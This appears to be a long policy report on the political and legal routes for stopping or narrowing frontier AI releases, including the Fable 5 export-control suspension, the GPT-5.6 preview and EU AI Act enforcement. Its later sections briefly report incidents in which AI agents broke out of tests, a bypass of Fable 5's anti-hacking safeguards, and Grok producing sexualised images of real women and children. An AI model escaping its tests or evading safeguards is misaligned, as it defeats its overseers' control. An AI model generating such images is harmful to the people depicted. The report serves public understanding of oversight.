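SB 53, which he signed a year later, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its strictest duties fall on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must follow the safety framework it publishes. By the day it releases a new model, it must also publish a report that summarises its assessment of catastrophic risks, the results, and how far outsiders took part. The developer may not make materially false statements about those risks. The law doesn't set a level of risk above which a model must stay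 off the market, and no official has to approve the report.

Of the duties in SB 53, the duty to follow the framework comes closest to restricting a release. If a company has promised not to launch a certain kind of model without certain safeguards and does so anyway, the state attorney general can sue. The only penalty SB 53 provides is a fine of at most $1 million per violation. If delay cost $200 million a week, an invented figure, the certainty of avoiding that fine would justify waiting only about 50 minutes. The company can also weaken its framework first, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A separate California law on unfair competition lets the attorney general ask a court to stop unlawful business practices, and a judge might conceivably apply it to a launch that broke a framework.

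Two more California laws from September 2026 concern outside checks. AB 1405 deals with the registration of AI auditors (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). SB 813 tells a state agency to set standards by January 2028 for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in AI risks. Its author described the scheme as voluntary (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). Under the final text, developers do not need an audit to release a model (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). A court hearing a claim for damages may take an audit into account, so an audited company might find it easier to defend itself. This gives developers some reason to pay for an audit, but not to delay a release until it is finished.

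### New York and Illinois

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The amended Act dropped both this prohibition and a requirement for annual independent audits, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The final version also lacks the whistleblower protections of earlier drafts and has lower fines, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

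This is close to what Culpepper would predict. New York officials could still say they had passed an AI safety law, and few voters would have known that it no longer included the provision that could stop a launch. Another explanation is that Governor Kathy Hochul wanted to match California's law, and similar rules do benefit companies that have to obey both. But California's law can't be used to block a release, so matching it meant that New York's couldn't be either.

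Illinois restored the audits in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. Large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law's framework requirements. They must also report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if people are in imminent danger. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) adds that the state can publish a list of compliant developers, so a company that fails to comply risks some embarrassment as well as a fine.

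| Law | When its main duties start | Duties that bear on a release | Maximum fine | Power to block a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a risk report by launch day and follow the company's own framework | $1 million per violation | None |
| California SB 813 | Standards due by January 2028 | None, since audits are voluntary | None | None |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety plan and a report on each model | $1 million, then $3 million | None |
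| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 and January 2028 | Publish a framework and risk reports, and pay for a yearly audit | $1 million, then $3 million | None |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because frontier developers sell their models everywhere. The standard mainly requires disclosure. A risk report can show a reporter or a worried customer that a company skipped a test, and having to publish the report may lead the company to test more carefully. But a developer that publishes alarming results can still release its model the same day. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, lets officials restrict or withdraw a model.

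### Eighteen months and seven weeks

These laws also take effect slowly compared with how fast models change. The Illinois audits begin on 1 January 2028, almost 18 months after Pritzker signed the law. A company that first becomes large enough to qualify after that date gets another 90 days, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many test results into a single capabilities index, on which the leading model has kept its lead for a median of seven weeks. At that rate, the leading model would change about 11 times between the signing and the start of the audit duty.

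Legislatures can move faster. SB 53 took effect about three months after Newsom signed it, though even that is nearly twice the median lead. The delay also matters less for an audit of a company's procedures than for an audit of one model, because the procedures may outlast any one model. An auditor who finds a weak testing process in 2028 could still improve later releases. But nobody worried about a particular model in the summer of 2026 could have expected the Illinois law to affect it.

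### Attempts to override state law

Congress could override, or preempt, these laws but has not. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

President Trump's administration then tried to override state AI laws without Congress. In a December 2025 executive order, Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them and denied some broadband funds to states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal regulation overrides laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The privacy group EPIC argues in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) that neither the president nor an agency has the power to override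 state AI laws.

Federal pressure seems to have worked on some states anyway. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the developer xAI and the Justice Department. EPIC said that the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements. In February, the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that a frontier AI bill was "unfixable", and the bill did not pass. Legislators can therefore also make concessions before they are forced to, when a more powerful government threatens them.

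Sponsoring the Utah bill did not stop Republican Doug Fiefia from beating a sitting state senator by 69.5% to 30.5% in a June primary, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). He now plans to reintroduce the bill.

In June, a bipartisan House draft proposed freezing state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said of such a freeze at an event (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). In July, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from adding duties for developers on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. On 19 November, after Democrats had won the House, Trahan released an outline that would instead let states keep any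 law stricter than the federal one. Obernolte hasn't agreed to her changes.

No state law in force can block a release, so overriding all of them would hardly change what developers may launch. But if a state later wanted to restore New York's original prohibition, perhaps after an accident, it might no longer have the power to do so.

### Campaign money and the midterms

The AI industry has also tried to influence who writes the laws. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. It favours federal rules over state ones. Its donors include Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First, which has ties to Anthropic, supports candidates who want stricter rules.

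The two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries and then largely stopped, according to an analysis by The Intercept cited in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). Only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races, and The Intercept attributes the retreat to the public's dislike of data centers and AI. Leading the Future's best-known target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's Assembly. He lost his congressional primary. Gold reported that an early advertisement for a candidate the network supported in Texas didn't mention AI directly. The advertisement and Bores's defeat both fit Culpepper's argument that business does better when voters aren't thinking about its issue, though a single defeat could have many causes.

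In November Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Some of them concluded that voters had rejected the AI industry. Representative Greg Casar called the results an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake" (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). An NBC exit poll seemed to support him: more than half of voters said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice.

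Democrats would quite possibly have won the same majorities in the 2026 midterms if nobody had mentioned AI. The Associated Press's survey of about 80,000 voters agreed with the CBS exit poll that the economy and the state of democracy were voters' top concerns (Boston 25 News, *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms*, 2026). Boak, Yoo and Lodhi (2026), in *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections*, put inflation first among the reasons for the result, and over half of voters called government corruption crucial to their vote. The local votes against data centers are also narrower than they appear. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes in *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that some only changed zoning or approval rules.

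But legislators act on what they think won them their seats. If enough Democrats believe the issue of AI helped them win, they will spend time on it in 2027, whether or not it did. Their attention might make AI matter more to voters by the next election.

### Bans, licences and the votes they need

The boldest federal proposal would let the government block releases. In September 2026, Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders presented a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, and some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

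In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar define superintelligence to include any system that matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. On a loose reading, that might already cover models on sale today. A company would have good grounds to dispute the definition in court, and the case could outlast several generations of models.

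The *Los Angeles Times* considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Its chances are better in a Democratic one, but still poor. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, which uses prolonged debate to block a vote, and Democrats have 56 seats. Trump has resisted broad oversight of AI and could veto the bill. If every member voted, overriding him would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so a united Democratic Party would still need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Not all Democrats support a ban.

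A narrower law has better prospects. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has asked for more than reporting duties, including government authority to halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks.

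### Hearings

Congressional committees can investigate without the president's signature. They can subpoena witnesses and documents, and lying to them is a crime, so a subpoena is much stronger than a letter from one senator. Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face. Hawley is a Republican, so he will lose any committee chair he holds when Democrats take over the Senate in January. But Lau and colleagues list AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents among the subjects that Democrats and outside groups want Congress to examine.

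Hearings usually come too late to affect the release that prompted them. They can affect later ones, because executives who expect questions under oath about skipped tests have a reason not to skip them. This raises Δ*p* in the decision rule. A committee could also ask for a model's test results before its launch. The company might object that the results would help hackers or competitors, and the model could easily launch before that dispute is settled.

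Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that developers use, recently made a concession before a hearing. Congress wanted to know how Nvidia's restricted chips had reached China. In the weeks before Nvidia's chief executive was due to testify in early December, the company announced new checks, including a rule that some cloud companies abroad must verify where its chips are. Lau and colleagues don't claim that the hearings caused the change, and Nvidia also faced tighter export rules. Still, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's model predicts this kind of concession, since the company added checks that might satisfy legislators and went on selling chips.

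The Nvidia affair will take up some of legislators' limited time. Several incoming committee leaders have also lobbied against a special House panel on AI to protect their own authority. If responsibility stays divided, a developer may have to answer many questions from different committees while none of them follows a release closely.

### Cambridge stops an experiment

Legislators have halted technologies before. In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for recombinant DNA research, which joins genetic material from different organisms. Some Harvard scientists feared that an altered microbe could escape. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held crowded public hearings, and on 7 July the city council voted for a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments. The universities complied with the moratorium, which the council later extended.

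The city appointed a review board of residents, most of whom knew little about the field. They questioned scientists on both sides for months, and in January 1977 they recommended that the research go ahead with stricter safeguards than federal guidelines required. The council wrote this into law in February. The moratorium had lasted seven months, and the city now had a local body to supervise the work.

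It worked because the experiments needed a specific building in a city whose council had authority over public health. Researchers could still go elsewhere, and Tom Maniatis, a molecular biologist at Harvard, moved to the California Institute of Technology to continue his work.

San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, can't do the same. SB 53 overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Even without that clause, a company could train a model in Texas and sell it from servers in Virginia. Cities can still use their power over land to restrict data centers, and some have used their power over what their own agencies buy to ban facial recognition. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would address data centers nationally, but it too would not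 restrict finished models.

### Congress stops paying for an airliner

In 1971 Congress ended the American attempt to build a supersonic airliner, which Boeing was developing mostly at public expense. Campaigners had warned for years about sonic booms and airport noise, scientists had begun to worry about the upper atmosphere, and many economists thought the aircraft would never pay for itself. President Richard Nixon supported it, as did the unions whose members would build it. In March the House voted to cut off the money, and the Senate did the same by 51 votes to 46. The House vote was among the first under a new rule that recorded how each member voted on an amendment, so voters could now find out whether their representative had supported the aircraft.

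Boeing gave up the project because private investors wouldn't replace the federal money. Congress had stopped only the American aircraft, and Britain and France carried on with Concorde, which began passenger flights in 1976.

Nixon couldn't save the airliner with a veto, because a president can't veto Congress's refusal to spend. In 2027, likewise, Democrats in Congress would lack the votes to license AI models over Trump's objection, but they could refuse money without his consent. But frontier developers don't depend on public money as Boeing did. Investors can supply what they need, as Anthropic's record public offering showed. Congress could forbid federal agencies to buy a model that hadn't passed an independent test, but the developer could still sell it to everyone else.

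Developers would be more vulnerable to pressure from Congress if they needed a bailout. In October 2026 progressive Democrats in the House introduced a resolution against bailing out AI companies if the boom collapses. Nobody is proposing a bailout now, but if Anthropic's revenue fell far short of its spending commitments, it might have to ask for public help. Congress could demand a say over releases in return.

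## Regulators and executive agencies: the power to stop or narrow a release

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used a 2018 export law to take two frontier models off the market in a day, although Congress has never passed a law designed to stop the release of such a model. Regulators and government departments can act faster than legislatures because the laws they use already exist. But most of their officials never stand for election, so they have less reason to follow public opinion.

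### How concern reaches an agency

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), by the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz, compares two ways for Congress to supervise agencies. With "police patrols", legislators inspect samples of an agency's work for mistakes. With "fire alarms", legislators give citizens and interest groups ways to complain, such as hearings and lawsuits, and step in when somebody does. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators prefer fire alarms because patrols waste time on faults that no voter cares about, while legislators can take credit for answering a complaint.

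Agencies can supervise companies in the same way. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, collects complaints from the public, and European data protection authorities have to look into those they receive. Relying on complaints is cheaper than inspecting every product, but somebody has to notice the harm, and ordinary people rarely can before a model launches. Companies and organised groups also find it easier to complain, since they have lawyers and know whom to contact.

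Concern can also reach an agency through its political superiors. A president can direct department heads, and legislators can question officials and cut agency budgets. Officials also read the news, which is how some of the cases below began.

People who think an agency is neglecting its duties can ask a court to make it act, but this takes years. In 1999 campaigners petitioned the US Environmental Protection Agency to regulate greenhouse gases from cars. It refused, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that its reasons were inadequate. In December 2009, ten years after the petition, the agency formally found that the gases endangered the public.

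### What agencies can do

An agency has the most control over a product that needs a licence before it can operate, as a nuclear power plant does. The company then has to prove its case, and it bears the cost of any delay. Neither the United States nor the European Union routinely licenses frontier models, so to stop a release, officials have to notice the danger themselves, find a legal ground and issue an order.

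Agencies can also demand information. A demand doesn't stop a launch, but the answers can support a later order, and a company that lies may face a fine, which raises *S* in the decision rule. Officials sometimes ask a company to wait. The company has no legal duty to agree, but it may if the same officials decide on its contracts or could order the delay. Outsiders have trouble challenging an informal request in court, and may never hear of it.

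### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters to block requests that could help hackers. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners, who used it to find and repair weaknesses in software. According to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told the government about the Fable launch several times and officials hadn't objected.

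Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. They referred him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who feared that attackers using such models could threaten the financial system. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about every developer's frontier models, not only Anthropic's. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

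At 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic argued that the flaw was minor and kept them running. Just after 5 p.m. it received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. He required a government licence before any foreign national could use either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had switched both models off for everyone.

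The order covered only foreigners, wherever they were. Under American export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as a "deemed export." Anthropic would therefore have had to exclude a Canadian working in Texas and its own foreign engineers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect at once and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Lutnick seems to have intended the models to go offline. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), when Amodei told him that they would have to, he replied that this was the goal.

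Experts disagreed with the government about how serious the flaw was. Anthropic tested several less capable models, including some from its competitors, and found that they could identify the same software weaknesses that Fable 5 had identified. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had seen Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with it. An administration official replied that no other model reached the level of Mythos. Even if Moussouris was right about this flaw, officials may still have had reason to worry, because a more serious bypass of the same safeguards would have exposed a much more dangerous model.

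Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to negotiate the models' return. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency tested its changes. Both initially said the changes weren't good enough, a US official told Axios. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to more than a hundred companies and some government agencies, according to *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026). The department also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the controls. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5, which had stayed offline, returned worldwide the next day.

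Fable 5 came back almost unchanged, but with a new filter that Anthropic said stopped the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often. The government gained more say over Anthropic's future models. Anthropic promised to give government evaluators earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to let them test the safeguards too. It also promised to report serious bypasses quickly and to supply staff and computing power for government research. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, adds that the company agreed to report malicious activity and help develop standards for later models.

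### A request to OpenAI

While Fable 5 was offline, the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch.

OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it gave a few "trusted partners" early access to GPT-5.6 and told the government who they were (Combs, 2026, *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*). Sam Altman told employees that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to the Miami Herald. CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. The company released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after early access began.

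The White House denied that it had approved anything. "No such permission is required or granted," an official told Axios, adding that companies alone decide the timing and scope of their releases. In his executive order of 2 June, President Trump had ruled out compulsory licensing and told agencies to set up a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government access to new models up to 30 days early. OpenAI also described its limits as voluntary, according to Fortune (2026), but said it didn't want this kind of government access process to become the long-term default (Gold, in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

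OpenAI seems to have agreed to the preview to avoid being forced to withdraw the model later. Two weeks earlier, the government had made Anthropic withdraw a model after launch, and OpenAI could expect similar treatment if it refused. Waiting 13 days to sell GPT-5.6 widely would have hurt OpenAI much less than losing the model after launch. In July, CNBC cited two people who said that the administration now decided which companies got early access to frontier models (reposted by ChinaTechNews as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). The White House again denied giving approvals.

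### Who wanted the restrictions

There is little evidence that public concern caused either restriction. Detailed accounts of the Fable 5 suspension describe worried companies and security officials but don't mention polls, campaigns or complaints from the public. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 launched.

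Anthropic had also lost some officials' trust over an earlier version of Mythos. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive it, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the officials suspected of links to China. Press reports identified the company as SK Telecom, which denied any such links.

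The Commerce Department didn't publish the order or say what the threat was, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive*. Officials who wanted to reassure anxious voters would have had good reason to publicise it. The White House was similarly reluctant to take credit for limiting GPT-5.6.

Public concern may still have contributed. Before Mythos appeared in April, the administration had boasted of removing rules for AI developers, and news coverage of the model's hacking ability may have made it politically safer to intervene. But nobody has documented such an influence, and fear of cyberattacks explains the change well enough on its own. Amazon's warning worked much like McCubbins and Schwartz's fire alarms, but it came from a company whose chief executive was already talking to the White House.

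### Italy and ChatGPT

The public's part is easier to trace in Italy's decision to block ChatGPT in 2023. That March, a fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. The Italian data protection authority, the Garante, opened its order of 30 March by noting the many media reports about the service. It objected that OpenAI hadn't properly told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for training on it and didn't check users' ages.

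OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy within about a day. In April the Garante published conditions for its return, and OpenAI restored access on 28 April. OpenAI had added a clearer privacy notice, a question about users' ages, and a form that people across the European Union could use to object to training on their data. The Garante had changed the terms of the service without reducing ChatGPT's capabilities.

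Elected politicians don't seem to have asked for the block. Deputy Prime Minister Matteo Salvini called it disproportionate. The Garante could act alone because OpenAI had no establishment in the European Union at the time. OpenAI later set one up in Ireland, which made the Irish authority its main privacy regulator. Another national authority would now find it harder to act alone.

### Grok's sexualised images

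In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by X's owner, xAI, to undress women and children in photographs. Grok often did so and posted the results in public replies. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Victims could see the images and complain immediately, and many countries already banned such material.

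| Authority | Date in 2026 | Action |
|---|---|---|
| India's technology ministry | 2 January | Gave X 72 hours to remove unlawful content and report on its safeguards |
| Indonesia | 10 January | Blocked Grok, then restored it conditionally on 1 February |
| Malaysia | 11 January | Blocked Grok, then restored it on 23 January |
| Ofcom, the British media regulator | 12 January | Opened an investigation of X under the Online Safety Act |
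| California's attorney general | 14 January | Opened an investigation, followed two days later by an order to stop |
| The Philippines | Mid-January | Blocked Grok, then restored it about a week later |
| European Commission | 26 January | Opened proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act |

X first responded on 9 January by limiting image generation in Grok's public replies to paying subscribers. People could still use the separate Grok app without paying, and the British prime minister's office called the change insulting to victims. On 14 January X said it had stopped Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for all users worldwide. It also said it would block users from generating such images in countries where they were illegal. In early February, Reuters reporters found that Grok still produced some sexualised images of people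 who hadn't consented.

So many authorities acted in January that outsiders can't tell which of them led X to act. Some of the most serious restrictions applied only where the law already required them, which suggests that legal risk mattered more to X than embarrassment. Public complaint clearly helped cause the response, but people were complaining about harm they could see. If an unreleased model is able to hack a bank, that ability has no victims yet who could complain to a regulator.

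### Europe's late launches

Privacy complaints have also delayed AI products in the European Union. On 6 June 2024 the privacy group noyb complained to authorities in 11 European countries about Meta's plan to train its models on Europeans' public posts. Eight days later Meta agreed to pause the plan at the request of the Irish Data Protection Commission. It said it couldn't launch its assistant, Meta AI, in Europe for the time being because the assistant would be second-rate without local data. Meta launched the assistant there in March 2025, with fewer features than in the United States.

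This is probably the clearest case of public complaint delaying an AI release, and it shows how organised the complaint had to be. The privacy group noyb had lawyers acting for Meta's users, and it could point to a specific legal duty and a date when the training would start. The delay lasted about nine months, far longer than the American restrictions on GPT-5.6.

Google released its chatbot Bard in most of the world in May 2023 but left out the European Union. It postponed a planned EU launch in June after the Irish authority said it hadn't received enough information on privacy, and released Bard there in July. OpenAI left the European Union out when it launched its video generator Sora in December 2024, and added it the following February. Meta's licence for the Llama 3.2 models that can process images, released in September 2024, excluded individuals and companies based in the European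 Union. Meta had blamed what it called an unpredictable regulatory environment there.

In each of these cases the developer released its product elsewhere while Europeans waited. European regulators can narrow a release, but a developer can keep selling to the rest of the world unless it prefers to offer one version everywhere. None of the delays resulted from the AI Act's safety rules, which the European Commission couldn't yet enforce.

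### The Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which include all frontier models. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to be in this category if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of these models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and misuse, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them.

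The Commission would normally take several steps before restricting a model. It would first ask the developer for documents and other information. If these weren't enough, or if it wanted to investigate a systemic risk, it could test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer would have to provide access. The Commission could then make the developer comply with its duties or reduce the risk. Where necessary, it could order the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Instead, it could accept the developer's promises and make them binding.

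A developer that breaks the rules, or refuses to obey such an order, can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a hypothetical turnover of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion. If waiting cost it $200 million a week, as in the earlier invented example, being certain to avoid that fine would justify a delay of seven and a half weeks, compared with about 50 minutes for California's maximum fine of $1 million.

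The AI Act also gives outsiders ways to alert regulators, but these are mostly for specialists. A panel of independent scientists can formally alert the AI Office to a systemic risk, and companies that build products on a model can complain about its developer. Members of the public can complain to national authorities about AI systems, a category that covers finished products such as chatbots, so someone worried about a model's capabilities would do better to persuade a scientist on the panel.

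### What the Commission has used so far

As of early December 2026, the Commission had used only its power to ask for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. More than 30 companies had to explain how they complied with copyright rules and summarise their training data. Developers of the most capable models also received questions about security, testing by outsiders and how they monitor models after release.

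In October the Commission's head of technology policy, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office had found the documents the two companies disclosed voluntarily insufficient. On 6 November the office asked both companies for more detail about the incidents in which their agents had broken out of tests, including how many there were and which happened in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that Brussels had learned of some from the press.

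Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents, because it regulates models on the European market and some of the agents were still in testing (Constantin, 2026, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). A Commission official said the Commission won't apply the rules during tests, but will if a model escapes and affects the European market (Punto Informatico, *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). This reading would let the Commission act on an unreleased model only after it had caused trouble, and a developer could challenge it in court.

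Virkkunen has said a company that calls its own system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. She also suspected such warnings might be marketing. She told reporters in Lisbon that the first steps are always requests for information and that formal investigations may follow. If each stage takes months, the Commission could easily finish examining a model after its developer has replaced it.

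### An administration that won't slow down

American agencies could move much faster, as the Fable 5 order shows, but the president they answer to has rejected slowing AI down. On 29 September Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. The same day he and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, NDTV Profit reported.

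On 3 December officials and the companies agreed on dates. By the end of the year, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor its models' safety, and its board committee "will aim" to review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A company can do all this and still release any model it chooses. But the auditors may be useful if they find faults that a company then has to fix or explain.

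The public can't judge the government's own testing either. In August the White House finished the voluntary framework for testing frontier models that Trump had ordered in June. It hadn't released the framework when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* was published, so voters who wanted stricter tests couldn't check what it required. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes similar uncertainty about the "trusted partner" programme, which gives companies access to advanced models before the public.

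### The FTC inquiry

The FTC's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic is the closest an American regulator has come to acting on public worries about AI safety. The agency confirmed in October that it had sent both companies subpoenas. Each was more than 50 pages long, and the FTC sought records on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The agency also reportedly plans to question senior executives under oath.

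The FTC can sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices. It might treat a developer's promise of safeguards it didn't have as deception, so even voluntary commitments could have some legal force. The agency can also make companies delete models. In 2021 it made the photo app company Everalbum delete algorithms it had developed from users' photographs without proper consent. But the FTC usually acts after harm has occurred, and it has no power to license a frontier model before launch.

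The timing suggests that public concern contributed to the inquiry, which came as worries about frontier models were growing, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The summer's break-ins had also given the agency reason enough to investigate. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, sits on the White House's AI task force, which Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* describes as more interested in American leadership in AI than in regulation. Ferguson has suggested that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests hack someone. Holding companies liable for harm is compatible with Trump's position, but ordering them to delay releases would not be.

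State attorneys general don't work for the president, and voters elect most of them directly. Eight of them sued OpenAI in October under consumer protection laws, over ChatGPT's risks to young people's safety and mental health. As with Instagram, children's safety was an issue that voters understood and that state officials could pursue under these laws.

### Expertise and legal authority

Officials need developers' help to understand what they are regulating. Anthropic and OpenAI had to send engineers to Washington before the government would clear their models, and Anthropic now supplies computing power for government tests. Virkkunen said companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents have been doing. An agency that gets most of its knowledge from a developer may miss a danger the developer has missed, or accept the developer's view of which dangers matter. It may also overreact,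 as Moussouris thought the Commerce Department did.

The Commerce Department may not have had the power to suspend Fable 5. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, by the law firm Mayer Brown in Mondaq, explains that Lutnick relied on two provisions. One covers emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other covers exports that could end up with military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The department had never treated a model itself as a controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that using software over the internet was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over this kind of remote access. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground".

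One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. But the department lifted the controls in less than three weeks, so the courts may never decide whether they were lawful. That uncertainty favours the government in the short run, because a developer that defied an order would risk criminal penalties and could wait months for a ruling. But it also makes the power less dependable over time. If a court rejects this use of export law, officials will need another legal basis for stopping a release, and Congress hasn't written a law for that.

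### Safety orders and political disputes

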